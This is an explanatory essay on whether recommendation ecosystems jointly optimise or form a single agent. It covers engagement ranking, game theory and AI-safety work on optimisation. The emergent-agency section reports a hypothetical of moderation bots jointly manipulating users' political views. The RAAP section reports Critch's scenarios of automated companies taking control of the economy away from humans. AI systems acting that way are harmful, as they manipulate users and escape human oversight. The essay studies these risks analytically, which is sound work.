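# Recommendation algorithms and platforms as one system: whether they jointly optimise, and whether they form a single agent

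## The parts of the system and the two questions about it

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon, and pick the advertisements shown among these items.

A recommender's output affects what creators make, what advertisers pay for, what users do next and what rival platforms build, and these effects return to the recommender as new data or competition. The recommenders, platforms, creators, advertisers and users whose choices affect one another make up a recommendation ecosystem, and nobody runs it. Whether the ecosystem as a whole optimises something and whether it is a single agent are separate questions, but people conflate them when they talk about "the algorithm"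 as though one thing with one purpose were behind every feed.

### How a recommender builds a feed

Platform companies may care about advertising revenue, contented users or civic goals, but these goals are little help to software picking the next post for one person, because nobody can trace a single pick to next year's revenue. Arvind Narayanan makes this point in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and it explains why almost every social media recommender ranks by predicted engagement. Engagement means measured user responses such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. A platform gets some of this data within seconds for every item it shows, and the company hopes that engagement is a good enough proxy for its broader goals.

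Recommendation runs in stages. The first, candidate retrieval, narrows the pool of posts, because scoring every post for every user would take far too long. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a common method, the two-tower model. One neural network turns the platform's data about a user into a list of numbers, $u$, and a second turns each item into a list of the same length, $v$. Training brings $u$ and $v$ close together when users like that one engage with items like that one. Retrieval then selects the few hundred items whose $v$ is most similar to the user's $u$, often measured by the dot product $u \cdot v$. According to the documentation that X released with its code in May 2026, its system draws one pool of candidates from accounts the user follows and another from a two-tower search over everybody else's posts.

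A heavier model then estimates, for each remaining item, how likely the user is to respond in each of several ways. X's model predicts fifteen responses, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. Meta's page on the *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* lists less obvious predictions, such as the chance that a viewer will leave within three seconds, reuse the clip's audio, or share the clip outside Instagram.

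The platform has to turn these many predictions into one order, and the usual device is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

The model supplies the probabilities and people at the company choose the weights. X published its working weights in August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Suppose the model gives a post a 4% chance of a like from some viewer, 0.4% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.002% of a report. Multiplied by their weights, the first three add 0.02 each and the report subtracts about 0.005, so the score is roughly 0.055. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, never counts, and a report is on average more than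 a thousand times less probable than a like. X's developers added a note explaining this because some early readers of the code had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes.

X then re-ranks the posts. It lowers the score of each further post by the same author (by half each time, to a floor of a quarter), multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and moves similar posts apart. This sacrifices a little predicted engagement for a more varied feed. Other modules filter posts and insert advertisements. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so outsiders cannot check the whole process.

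Finally, users respond, the platform logs what they did, and the models train on the logs, so each ranking helps produce later training data. *PROMISE* (2026), a study on the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, trained its models by online learning, updating them as new logs came in.

Even inside one app, "the algorithm" is a loose name for several parts. In a conventional pipeline, according to *OneTrans-V2* (2026), engineers design, train and serve retrieval, preliminary ranking and final ranking independently. An early stage can therefore discard an item that a later stage would have ranked first. *UniRec* (2026), which works with dozens of prediction objectives, treats consistency between the stages as something to measure and improve. *OneTrans-V2* goes further and runs all three stages as tasks of one model. This work suggests that the parts of a recommender do not agree by default.

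The target is also a compromise. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025) acknowledges that no single signal fully captures user satisfaction, yet reports success as a 1.39% rise in time spent in the Kuaishou app. Because engagement signals are noisy, Meta trained a model on thousands of daily survey answers to try to capture satisfaction better, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*.

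### Who acts on whom

What would it take to optimise the ecosystem on purpose? Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, give a stylised answer for a single platform. Put users and creators in one space of tastes, and let $u \cdot c$ be the value that user $u$ gets from creator $c$. An ordinary recommender matches each user to the best creator available, and it can do this for one user without considering any other. Now imagine a recommender with the power to move creators about, so that it chooses the whole configuration $g$ of their positions:

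$$g^* = \arg\max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\, u \cdot g_{c^*(u;g)} \,\right]$$

Here $c^*(u;g)$ is the creator who suits user $u$ best under configuration $g$, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. This problem no longer splits up user by user. Moving a creator towards one audience takes something away from another, and whether the move pays depends on where all the other creators stand. Boutilier and colleagues, who wrote as Google researchers, say that few if any large platforms attempt optimisation of this kind. (Nor is it obvious that anybody should want them to: the formula leaves out what creators want.)

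Creators also adapt. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites evidence that US politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. Two weeks after X published its weights, Houghton (2026) briefed musicians on native video, reply loops and link penalties in *X Opens Algorithm*. But creators' own numbers are a poor guide to what will succeed. In a 2016 study that Narayanan describes, the best model explained no more than half the variance in retweets and did hardly better than a model that ignored the tweet's content. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms also tend to change their weights often, which changes what they reward.

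Advertisers bid for places in the feed, and an advertising system typically weighs each bid by the estimated chance that the user will act on the advertisement. Better estimates therefore change what the places are worth. According to Meta's own figures (2026), a new ranking model launched on Instagram in late 2025 led to 3% more conversions (purchases and similar actions) and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users. Advertisers adapt as creators do. Narayanan gives the example of advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that a little morbid curiosity is enough to make a disgusting one look successful.

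Users can complain or open a different app, so platforms watch one another. TikTok's success pushed Instagram and Facebook towards feeds that depend less on whom a person follows. Instagram then had to reverse some of its changes after an outcry from users.

Platforms decide on smaller changes by A/B test. They show one random group of users an altered ranking, compare that group with a control group, and keep the alteration if the chosen measure improves. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that platforms do this routinely to maximise engagement. They also explain that the comparison can mislead because people in the control group still see and react to what people in the test group do, so the control group does not show what the platform would look like without the change. A company that runs thousands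 of these tests can therefore still misjudge its effect on the system around it.

### One video on several platforms

As a hypothetical example, a home cook posts a twenty-second clip about peeling garlic to Instagram. The clip has no viewing history yet, so the recommender has to rely mostly on its content to find likely viewers. For some of them, a lightweight model selects it as one of the hundred or so reels to be fully scored. Few of these viewers leave in the first three seconds, several reuse the audio, and the recommender soon relies more on this record than on the clip's subject. Facebook may also show the clip, since Meta runs both platforms and its *Facebook Reels AI system* can recommend content from Instagram.

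Then somebody downloads the clip and uploads it to X without credit. X's recommender has no access to the logs of the clip's success on Instagram, so it scores the clip from the behaviour of its own users. The uploader's small following may help. Antipov describes a boost in X's code for little-seen posts that are less than a day old and come from accounts with up to 1,000 followers, which lifts them towards roughly fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. Viewers copy the link into group chats, and copying a link has the largest positive weight of the familiar actions. Within days a dozen cooks have filmed their own versions for both apps, a seller of garlic presses has raised its bids, and both companies' models are training on the results.

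Nobody decided that two rival platforms should fill up with garlic clips, although people made choices at nearly every step. The platforms did not need to communicate for this to happen, because one influenced the other through the copied clip.

### Utility, best response and equilibrium

Game theory has standard terms for this mutual adjustment. A player's *utility* is a number assigned to each outcome, higher for outcomes the player prefers. For a creator, it might be the number of views. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest utility, given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player is making a best response, so no player gains by changing only its own choice.

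In a simple example, two creators, Ana and Ben, share an audience of 100 viewers and care only about views. Each can give a video a plain title or a bait title. If both use plain titles, they split the audience evenly. If only one uses bait, that creator gets 70 viewers and the other gets 30. If both use bait, 20 viewers give up in disgust and the creators split the remaining 80.

| | Ben: plain | Ben: bait |
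|---|---|---|
| **Ana: plain** | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 30, Ben 70 |
| **Ana: bait** | Ana 70, Ben 30 | Ana 40, Ben 40 |

If Ben uses a plain title, Ana gets 70 viewers with bait and 50 with a plain title. If Ben uses bait, she gets 40 with bait and 30 with a plain title. Bait is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for Ben, so the only equilibrium is for both to use bait. They then get 40 viewers each, although each would get 50 if both used plain titles.

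If the two take turns making best responses, they reach this outcome from any cell of the table. If Ana feels guilty and goes plain for a week, her viewing figures give her a reason to go back. The outcome maximises neither their combined audience nor the audience of either one, though from outside it could look as if somebody were steering the pair towards bait.

The result depends on the numbers. If viewers grow wary and a lone bait title draws 45 instead of 70, it becomes an equilibrium for both creators to use plain titles, and it remains one for both to use bait. Which one they reach depends on where they start. Real creators don't have such a table. They learn by trial and error from noisy figures while platforms change the weights, so a real ecosystem may never settle.

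### Does the whole optimise, and is it an agent?

The optimisation question is whether the ecosystem as a whole moves towards a small set of states from many starting points, and returns to them after a disturbance. The agency question is whether the ecosystem itself has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them. Readers can easily mistake a careless answer to one question for an answer to the other.

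A system can optimise without being an agent. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, and rolls back if nudged. We can explain this without crediting the marble with a belief about where the bottom is. Ana and Ben are a less trivial case, because each of them has beliefs and goals. Their choices still converge on bait, but there is no third agent, Ana-and-Ben, who wants it.

An agent can also fail to optimise the outcome. A chess beginner playing a grandmaster wants to win, has views about the position and acts on them, which is agency by any ordinary standard, but loses anyway. A small political party can spend decades in the same situation. The beginner may still be optimising the choice of each move, as well as a beginner can judge, but that happens inside the agent. The optimisation question about the ecosystem concerns where feeds, content and behaviour actually end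 up. Proof that the ecosystem is an agent would not answer that question, and proof that it is not one would not show that it drifts at random.

### Emergent agency

AI safety researchers use the term "emergent agency" for the idea that a collective could have aims of its own. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call a behaviour emergent when a whole made of interacting parts exhibits it but none of the parts does individually. A mere accumulation of the parts' behaviour does not count. They divide emergent agency into emergent capabilities and emergent goals.

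An emergent capability is something that the collective can do and no member can do alone. Hammond and colleagues imagine three narrow AI tools, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of any one tool. An emergent goal is one that helps to predict what the collective does, whether or not the collective is good at achieving it. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals only where doing so is useful for prediction.

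Their termite colony example illustrates both halves. A single termite may be incapable of building a mound, while the colony has the capability to build one proficiently. It would also be unreasonable to model one termite as having the goal of building a mound, but that goal may predict the colony's behaviour very well.

The example closest to recommenders is a hypothetical group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot has a narrow task, either to increase engagement or to filter out content that users dislike. Together the bots could "subtly but systematically manipulate" users' political views, though nobody gave any of them a political task. The example leaves open how far the word "manipulate" is justified. Suppose the bots shift opinion one way, and then new users arrive whose clicks reward the opposite politics. If the bots' combined effect reverses, the political shift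 was a by-product of engagement. If the bots adjust to the new users and opinion keeps moving in the original direction, attributing a political goal to the bots starts to help predict what they do. The report's description of the example is consistent with either outcome.

Hammond and colleagues call the discussion of such phenomena in advanced AI "necessarily quite speculative", and note that their section is the only one in the report's catalogue of risks without a case study. They know of simple termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central coordination. But in early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models, and no example of any kind that posed an obvious risk. This lack of examples applies only partly to the recommendation ecosystem, because many of its members are people and companies,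 and some companies can reasonably be considered agents already.

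## What it means for a system without a planner to optimise

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) provides the criterion by which the marble in the bowl is an optimising system. Flint examines which states the whole system moves towards, and advises against searching for an optimiser, meaning a part that optimises the rest. This approach suits the recommendation ecosystem, which has no planner.

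### Target, basin and recovery

Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to end up in one of a small set of configurations, the *target set*. It does so from any starting configuration in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess $x$ and keeps moving it a little way downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero at the answer:

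$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

Starting from a guess of 1, the program moves to 1.004 on its first step and then gradually up to 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3, the next step gives 2.916 and the program works its way back down to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone interfered with it like this. The basin of guesses that lead to 1.414 has limits, so Flint's claim that the first guess can be any number is a little too broad. From −1 the program settles on −1.414, and from 100 its steps keep growing and it never settles.

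Billiard balls also come to rest, but if somebody moves one while they are rolling, they stop in a different arrangement. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit. Neither is an optimising system, because neither has a target it returns to.

Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and describes systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. *Robustness* is the range and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. A robot programmed to move a ball to the bottom of a valley could lift it over a fence that would stop a ball rolling on its own. *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. The robot and the ball divide cleanly, but a tree does not, though it is robust enough to grow back from a stump. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the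 robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the valley instead, but no similar change would redirect a ball rolling under gravity.

X's ranking is retargetable in this sense. X's engineers can alter which posts rank highly for every user by changing the weight on replies, which takes a few characters of code. No equivalent setting exists for Instagram, TikTok, X and all their creators together.

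Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, turn part of this into mathematics. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Let $p$ be a pattern of cells, $C$ a set of surroundings in which to place it, and $P$ a set of acceptable outcomes. Then

$$p \text{ is robust for } P \text{ within } C \iff \text{for every } c \in C,\ \text{the grid that starts as } p \text{ placed in } c \text{ reaches } P$$

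A pattern called an eater, for example, destroys the small moving patterns that run into it and ends up alone on the board. The larger $C$ is and the smaller $P$ is, the more $p$ looks like an optimising system. Krakovna and Kumar have not settled how to measure either size. This matters because any pattern immediately reaches a loose enough $P$, whatever its surroundings.

The result also depends on which features of the system the description includes. A list of the hundred most-watched creators may never stabilise, while the share of videos with bait titles stabilises within months. Both are reasonable descriptions of the same ecosystem, so anyone who chooses between them after seeing the data can choose the result they want.

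### The bottle cap and the liver

A system does not necessarily optimise a quantity just because that quantity would be much lower without the system. Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) gives two examples. A bottle would eventually lose its water without its cap, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Filan's bank balance would be far lower without his liver, and it is hard to think of anything else his liver could do that would raise the balance more. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

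Many parts of the recommendation ecosystem contribute to outcomes they don't optimise. Without phone chargers, the total time people spend watching short videos would collapse within a day or two, yet nobody thinks that chargers optimise watch time. Similarly, if outrage on a platform would fall by half without its recommender, then the recommender contributes to outrage, but it may be optimising something else, such as predicted replies.

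Flint replies to the bottle-cap case that the target is no smaller than the basin. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a spilled drop doesn't go back. In the liver case, he accepts that a person trying to make money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system. But he rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimises, which he compares to asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

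Filan instead prefers a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that somebody could tell whether an algorithm optimises by reading its code, without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had produced one. According to *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, no formal definition is generally accepted. Dovetail's researchers are willing to count even a simple attractor, such as the bottom of the bowl, as optimisation, but they regard agents as the more interesting class.

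Flint's approach is easier to use for the ecosystem as a whole, which has no single program to read. Filan's approach is better for a claim about one recommender, whose code and training objective somebody can inspect.

Filan later found that the simple test can also miss a part that is optimising. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines himself thinking hard about a game of Go and playing well. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he starts to play badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, even though he was trying to win. So an experimenter cannot tell whether a part was optimising for an outcome by removing the part and checking whether the outcome gets worse.

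### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that the word "optimisation" covers two different kinds of process. A *selection* process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep the best. A typical example is a search algorithm that tests one set of numbers after another and outputs the best one. A *control* process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which must correct its course in flight using what its sensors detect. *Control vs Selection*, an essay that applies the distinction to civilisation, describes how selection could do the missile's task, using a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back until the target turned up.

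The difference between selection and control affects how an observer can measure success. With selection, the options are available to compare, so an observer can measure how much better the winner is than an option chosen at random. A controller takes a single path, so an observer has to work out what would have happened otherwise, and different observers may reasonably disagree about that.

Many systems use both selection and control. A chess program controls a real game, in which every move counts, by searching through imagined games. Demski says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction, and he considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

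A recommender selects when it ranks candidate videos, and a platform selects when it runs A/B tests. Over a whole evening, recommendation looks more like control, because each video affects what the viewer will want next. Creators also undergo a kind of selection, since many of those whom nobody watches give up. A newcomer looking at the successful ones therefore sees the habits that survived.

The ecosystem as a whole has only one history, and nobody runs several rival ecosystems and picks the best. If it steers towards anything, it does so as a controller rather than by selecting among alternatives. Any claim about how well it steers therefore requires a model of what would have happened otherwise.

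Selection can also produce results that look planned. The essay *Optimisation* contrasts bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic with a hacker who finds a way into a secure system. The hacker predicts what will work, while the bacteria predict nothing and the resistant ones survive. According to the essay, political extremists are often right that things are suspiciously well set up to harm them, but they overestimate how much of this anyone designed. Someone whose feed seems built to infuriate them could make the same mistake.

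Planning and selection should respond differently to news. Suppose the large platforms announce that they will penalise bait titles from next month. Creators who understand why their titles work will start changing them now, while those who stumbled on bait without thinking about it will carry on until their views drop. Real creators behave in both ways, and the musicians' briefing on X's weights is an example of planning.

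### The five cases together

The table applies Flint's and Demski's ideas to the ball and four harder cases. The natural selection case is one population of bacteria in a dish with an antibiotic, so that selection has a definite target.

| System | Possible target | Recovers from | Fails after | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Ball at the bottom | A small push | A push over the rim | Neither |
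| Thermostat, heater and cold room | Room at 20 °C | A window open for a minute | A cut wire | Control |
| Bacteria with an antibiotic | Mostly resistant bacteria | Loss of some resistant bacteria | Removal of the antibiotic | Selection |
| Market for garlic presses | Price at which supply meets demand | One late shipment | A lasting rise in the cost of steel | Both |
| Recommendation ecosystem | Depends on the claim | A matter for evidence | A matter for evidence | Both, in its parts |

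The target of natural selection depends on the population and its environment. In a dish with the drug, resistant bacteria take over from many starting mixtures. Without the drug, resistance may become a burden and other strains may spread. The target of recommendation may likewise change when the platforms change their weights.

*The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, from the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, explains that modern microeconomics assumes people and companies each optimise their own satisfaction, often in conflict with one another. This doesn't guarantee that the market as a whole settles anywhere. When sellers have too many garlic presses, they cut the price, which brings the market back towards balance. In a speculative bubble, buyers who see a price rising rush in and drive it further up, though traders may be equally keen on profit in both cases. Whether their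 separate efforts amount to a single optimisation depends on how each trader's gains relate to the others', and in some games a single "potential function" describes that relation.

The definitions alone are not enough to fill in the ecosystem's row. Nobody can yet check the claim that the ecosystem optimises, because it doesn't specify a target.

### A walk to a restaurant

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out their steps. Such a process continues if somebody removes any one of its parts, whereas removing a thermostat stops it from controlling the temperature.

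Critch's introductory example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on any particular person leading. The people at the front choose the route and the people at the back follow, but who is at the front can change several times on the way. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to drop out.

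He suspects that wherever such a process is robust, a *control loop* keeps it going. In the walk, the loop is presumably that people notice when they have fallen behind and speed up. His main examples are imagined futures in which competing companies automate themselves until humans lose control of the economy. In one version they automate managers first, and in another engineers. The control loop in both is competitive pressure. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the order makes little difference.

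Competitive pressure in a feed works through a feedback loop. In the two-creator game, Ana gets fewer views whenever she tries plain titles, so she goes back to bait. If she retires instead, a newcomer can win her viewers but will face the same pressure to use bait, so anybody could fill her role. Among platforms, TikTok's success set off a similar loop at Instagram, and a different company could have played TikTok's part. But the outcry from Instagram's users was also feedback, and it pushed in the opposite direction, so an ecosystem can contain several loops that work against one another.

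The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, and the walk would end if they stopped wanting to. In the feed, Ana and Ben each want viewers, but neither wants a world full of bait. So the restaurant example shows how a process can survive changes of personnel, but not how a group could reach an outcome that none of its members is aiming for.

### An agent that runs on other agents

For readers who would like to treat such processes as agents, Critch offers an informal definition. It relies on the idea of a *Cartesian boundary*, the line between an agent and its environment, across which observations come in and actions go out. An agent $A$ is a robust agent-agnostic process running on the agents $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ if:

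- $A$'s boundary cuts across the boundaries of $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, and
- $A$ tends to keep functioning if somebody interferes with its implementation at the level of one of the $A_i$.

In the walk, the boundary would include each person's attention to the route but not, for example, their worries about work, so it would contain only part of each walker. Distracting one walker would not stop the process.

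Critch then recommends against using this definition to read his essay because treating these processes as agents "would introduce more confusion than it's worth", although he thinks the definition might lead to interesting research. He wants people to look for control loops that don't belong to any one of the people, companies or AI systems that usually feature in stories about the future. Calling such a loop an agent would lead readers to see it as another character and make assumptions about its motives.

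The definition also begins with "an agent $A$", so it assumes the agency that is in question. Its two conditions are easy to meet without agency. A traffic jam meets both, because it involves drivers' braking but not the rest of their lives, and it persists when one car turns off. Yet nobody would say that the jam has beliefs or goals. If the recommendation ecosystem met both conditions, that would show that it survives interference with its members, which bears on whether it optimises. To count as an agent, it would also need something like beliefs and goals.

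### What the ecosystem would have to show

Anyone who claims that the ecosystem optimises needs to state the target before looking at the results. "Engaging content" is too loose, since almost anything that people watch would qualify. A usable target might be that, within two years, at least 70% of the videos the large platforms recommend will last less than a minute. This rules out many outcomes, and it could turn out to be false. Without such a target, the claim runs into what *Defining optimization* lists as the problem of trivial targets: whatever a system ends up doing, somebody can say afterwards that it was optimising for that.

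The ecosystem would then have to reach the target from different starting points. It has only one history, so evidence has to come from parts of it, such as platforms that began with different users, catalogues and weights, or countries where different apps dominate. These parts are seldom independent. If Instagram copies TikTok and the two end up alike, this may show how the ecosystem makes its platforms more similar, but it is not two separate runs with the same result. Simulations can be run from many starting points, but they have to assume how people behave.

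An optimising system can have several end points. Flint includes a ball in a valley with more than one low point, and the version of Ana and Ben's game with two equilibria is similar. In that version, saying that the pair optimises means only that they will end up alike, not that they will end up with bait.

Finally, the outcome has to return after a disturbance, such as the loss of a leading creator, a change in one company's weights or the disappearance of an entire platform. Government bans and long outages are natural tests of this. An ecosystem can survive a disturbance without passing the test. Suppose a ban removes one video app, its users move to two others, and total viewing is back to normal within a month, but the share of very short videos settles at 40% instead of 70%. The ecosystem has recovered its viewing time but not the target in the example, so with respect to video length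 it has behaved like the billiard table.

An optimising system need not recover from every disturbance. A year-long power cut would destroy every recommender, just as felling and burning an entire forest would destroy its trees. A claim that a system optimises must therefore state which disturbances it covers and how long recovery may take. Filan's Go player illustrates what this test can and cannot show. If a platform vanishes and the same kinds of videos soon dominate again, this is evidence about the whole system. It does not show that the lost platform wasn't optimising, because that platform may have been promoting those videos as hard as it could, with a rival ready to take its place.

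### Optimising a quantity and increasing it by accident

Many claims about recommendation concern a quantity that keeps rising, such as total watch time, rather than a particular end state. Flint addresses this difficulty in the liver example, where a person trying to make money has a direction to go in but no final bank balance in mind. He still counts the person and the economy together as an optimising system, because the person can get around a fairly wide range of obstacles to making money.

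Obstacles also help to distinguish what a system optimises from what grows as a by-product. Data centres give off more heat as people watch more video. If engineers install cooler chips, the heat from each hour of video falls, and no company tries to restore it. By contrast, if a law banned autoplay, the companies might try longer videos, more notifications or better recommendations until people watched as much as before. If watch time recovered in several of these ways, that would be good evidence that the ecosystem optimises it. If watch time stayed down, its earlier growth might have come from autoplay and cheaper phones rather than from any tendency to overcome obstacles.

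Even a full return to two hours a night would not show that the ecosystem pushes watch time as high as it can. Two hours would be a target in Flint's sense, but people have limited free time, and many may simply settle back into a habit. One way to tell the difference is to see what happens when people get more free time. They would still watch for two hours if habit were the cause, but would watch longer if the ecosystem were pushing for more.

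Separate optimisers can also push a shared quantity too far without any of them intending it. David Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this accidental steering. In his simplest model, agent $i$ can move a measure by an amount $\alpha_i$, and beyond some threshold $a$ further increases harm what the agents want. The trouble arises when

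$$\alpha_i < a \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i > a$$

Agents can together cross a threshold that none of them could cross alone. Suppose viewers enjoy up to ten garlic-peeling videos a week and then get sick of the subject. If twelve cooks post one each, all twelve lose viewers. Whether the system is optimising depends on how the cooks respond. If some of them notice the drop and switch to onions, the number of garlic videos may hover around ten and return there whenever a newcomer joins in. If each cook instead posts twice as often to make up the lost views, the number keeps climbing and has no target to return to.

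## When separate optimisers climb one function, and when they do not

Whether the twelve cooks settle down or keep posting more depends on how one cook's gain relates to everybody else's. In the most orderly kind of game, a single function rises whenever any player does better by changing its own choice. The players then climb this function together, even if none of them knows it exists.

### The potential function

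The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the standard definition in 1996. Let $a$ and $b$ be any two options open to player $i$, let $r$ stand for the choices of all the other players, and let $u_i$ be player $i$'s utility. The game is a *potential game* if a single function $P$ of everybody's choices satisfies, for every player and every such $a$, $b$ and $r$,

$$u_i(b, r) - u_i(a, r) = P(b, r) - P(a, r)$$

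The left-hand side is what the player gains by switching from $a$ to $b$, and the right-hand side is the change in $P$. The condition is demanding because the same $P$ has to work for every player.

Ana and Ben's choice between plain and bait titles passes this test. Let $P$ be 0 when both use plain titles. Ana gains 20 viewers by switching to bait, so $P$ rises to 20. Ben then gains 10 by following her, which takes $P$ to 30. The numbers are the same if Ben switches first, so the function is consistent. Yet $P$ is highest when both use bait, which is also when their combined audience is lowest.

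Suppose the players in a potential game change their choices one at a time, and only when the change benefits the player making it. Each change raises $P$ by exactly the amount that player gains. Because $P$ rises every time, the players can never return to an earlier combination of choices. If the number of combinations is finite, the changes must end at one where no player can gain by moving alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. A game can have several such equilibria with different values of $P$, and the players stop at the first one they reach.

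The condition that they move one at a time matters. If two creators both start on the same one of two topics, each with 12 viewers, they get 6 viewers apiece. Each notices that the other topic has 12 unserved viewers, so both switch in the same week and share again. They could repeat this for ever, even though the game has a potential function and either creator could end the cycle by staying put for a week.

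### Three creators and two topics

Three creators each choose between topic A, with an audience of 18, and topic B, with an audience of 5. Creators on the same topic split its audience equally, and each wants as many viewers as possible. To calculate the potential, let the creators join their topics one after another and add up the share that each gets on arrival. With $n_A$ creators on A and $n_B$ on B,

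$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{n_A} \frac{18}{k} + \sum_{k=1}^{n_B} \frac{5}{k}$$

| Creators on A | Creators on B | Viewers for each on A | Viewers for each on B | Potential | Total viewers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 1.67 | 9.17 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 2.5 | 25.5 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 32 | 23 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | – | 33 | 18 |

If all three start on B, one soon leaves for the 18 viewers on A, and a second follows because 9 viewers are better than 2.5. The last creator has 5 viewers on B but would get 6 on A, a third of the 18, and so leaves too. This move gains the creator one viewer and raises the potential from 32 to 33. The other two creators lose 3 viewers each, and the five people who wanted topic B now have nothing to watch.

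The trio is an optimising system by Flint's definition. Every starting arrangement leads to all three creators on A, and if a sponsor pays one of them to spend a month on B, that creator returns when the money stops. Yet none of the three has $P$ as a goal, and no company chose it as an objective. Nor is it a measure of welfare, since both the viewers and the creators as a group were better off when $P$ was 32. (Whether it helps to treat the trio as an agent that has $P$ as its goal is a separate matter, which needs its own test.)

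The potential also avoids the problem of trivial targets. Anyone who knows the audiences and the sharing rule can calculate it before any creator moves, and its predictions could turn out to be wrong. For example, a fourth creator would get 4.5 viewers on A and 5 on B, so someone should start serving topic B.

The creators need not be alike. If one earns twice as much per viewer as another, the same moves are still profitable, and Monderer and Shapley define a version of the potential with a separate weight for each player. The sum can also include a creator's liking for a topic. A creator who enjoys topic B enough to give up two viewers for it would stay on B, and the potential, including that liking, would be highest with that creator there.

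### A game with no potential

A spammer hides a link in either the text or the image of each post, and the engineers who run the spam filter can check only one of the two. If they check the one with the link, they score 1 and the spammer scores −1. If they check the other, the scores are reversed.

Suppose the link is in the text and the engineers are checking text. The spammer gains 2 by moving the link to the image, and the engineers then gain 2 by checking images instead. The spammer gains 2 by moving the link back to the text, and the engineers gain 2 by checking text again. Both are now back where they started, but a potential would have risen by 8. A function has only one value at each point, so this game has no potential. The lecture slides *Congestion Games* (Endriss, 2024) give the same payoffs as a game of matching pennies and leave this proof as an exercise.

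The game has a Nash equilibrium, in which the spammer and the engineers each choose at random with equal chances. But if each side only reacts to its latest results, they will keep cycling through the same choices.

### Climbing and cycling

Many learners adjust in small steps instead of jumping between two options. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) analyses players who each adjust their own parameters to reduce their own *loss*, the negative of utility. The work was motivated mainly by neural networks that train against one another, but the mathematics applies to any players who learn this way.

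Take two players, where player 1 controls a number $x$ and has loss $\ell_1$, and player 2 controls $y$ and has loss $\ell_2$. Collect the second derivatives in a matrix $H$ and split it in two:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{\partial^2 \ell_1}{\partial x^2} & \dfrac{\partial^2 \ell_1}{\partial x\,\partial y} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial^2 \ell_2}{\partial y\,\partial x} & \dfrac{\partial^2 \ell_2}{\partial y^2} \end{pmatrix} = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(H + H^{\top}), \quad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(H - H^{\top})$$

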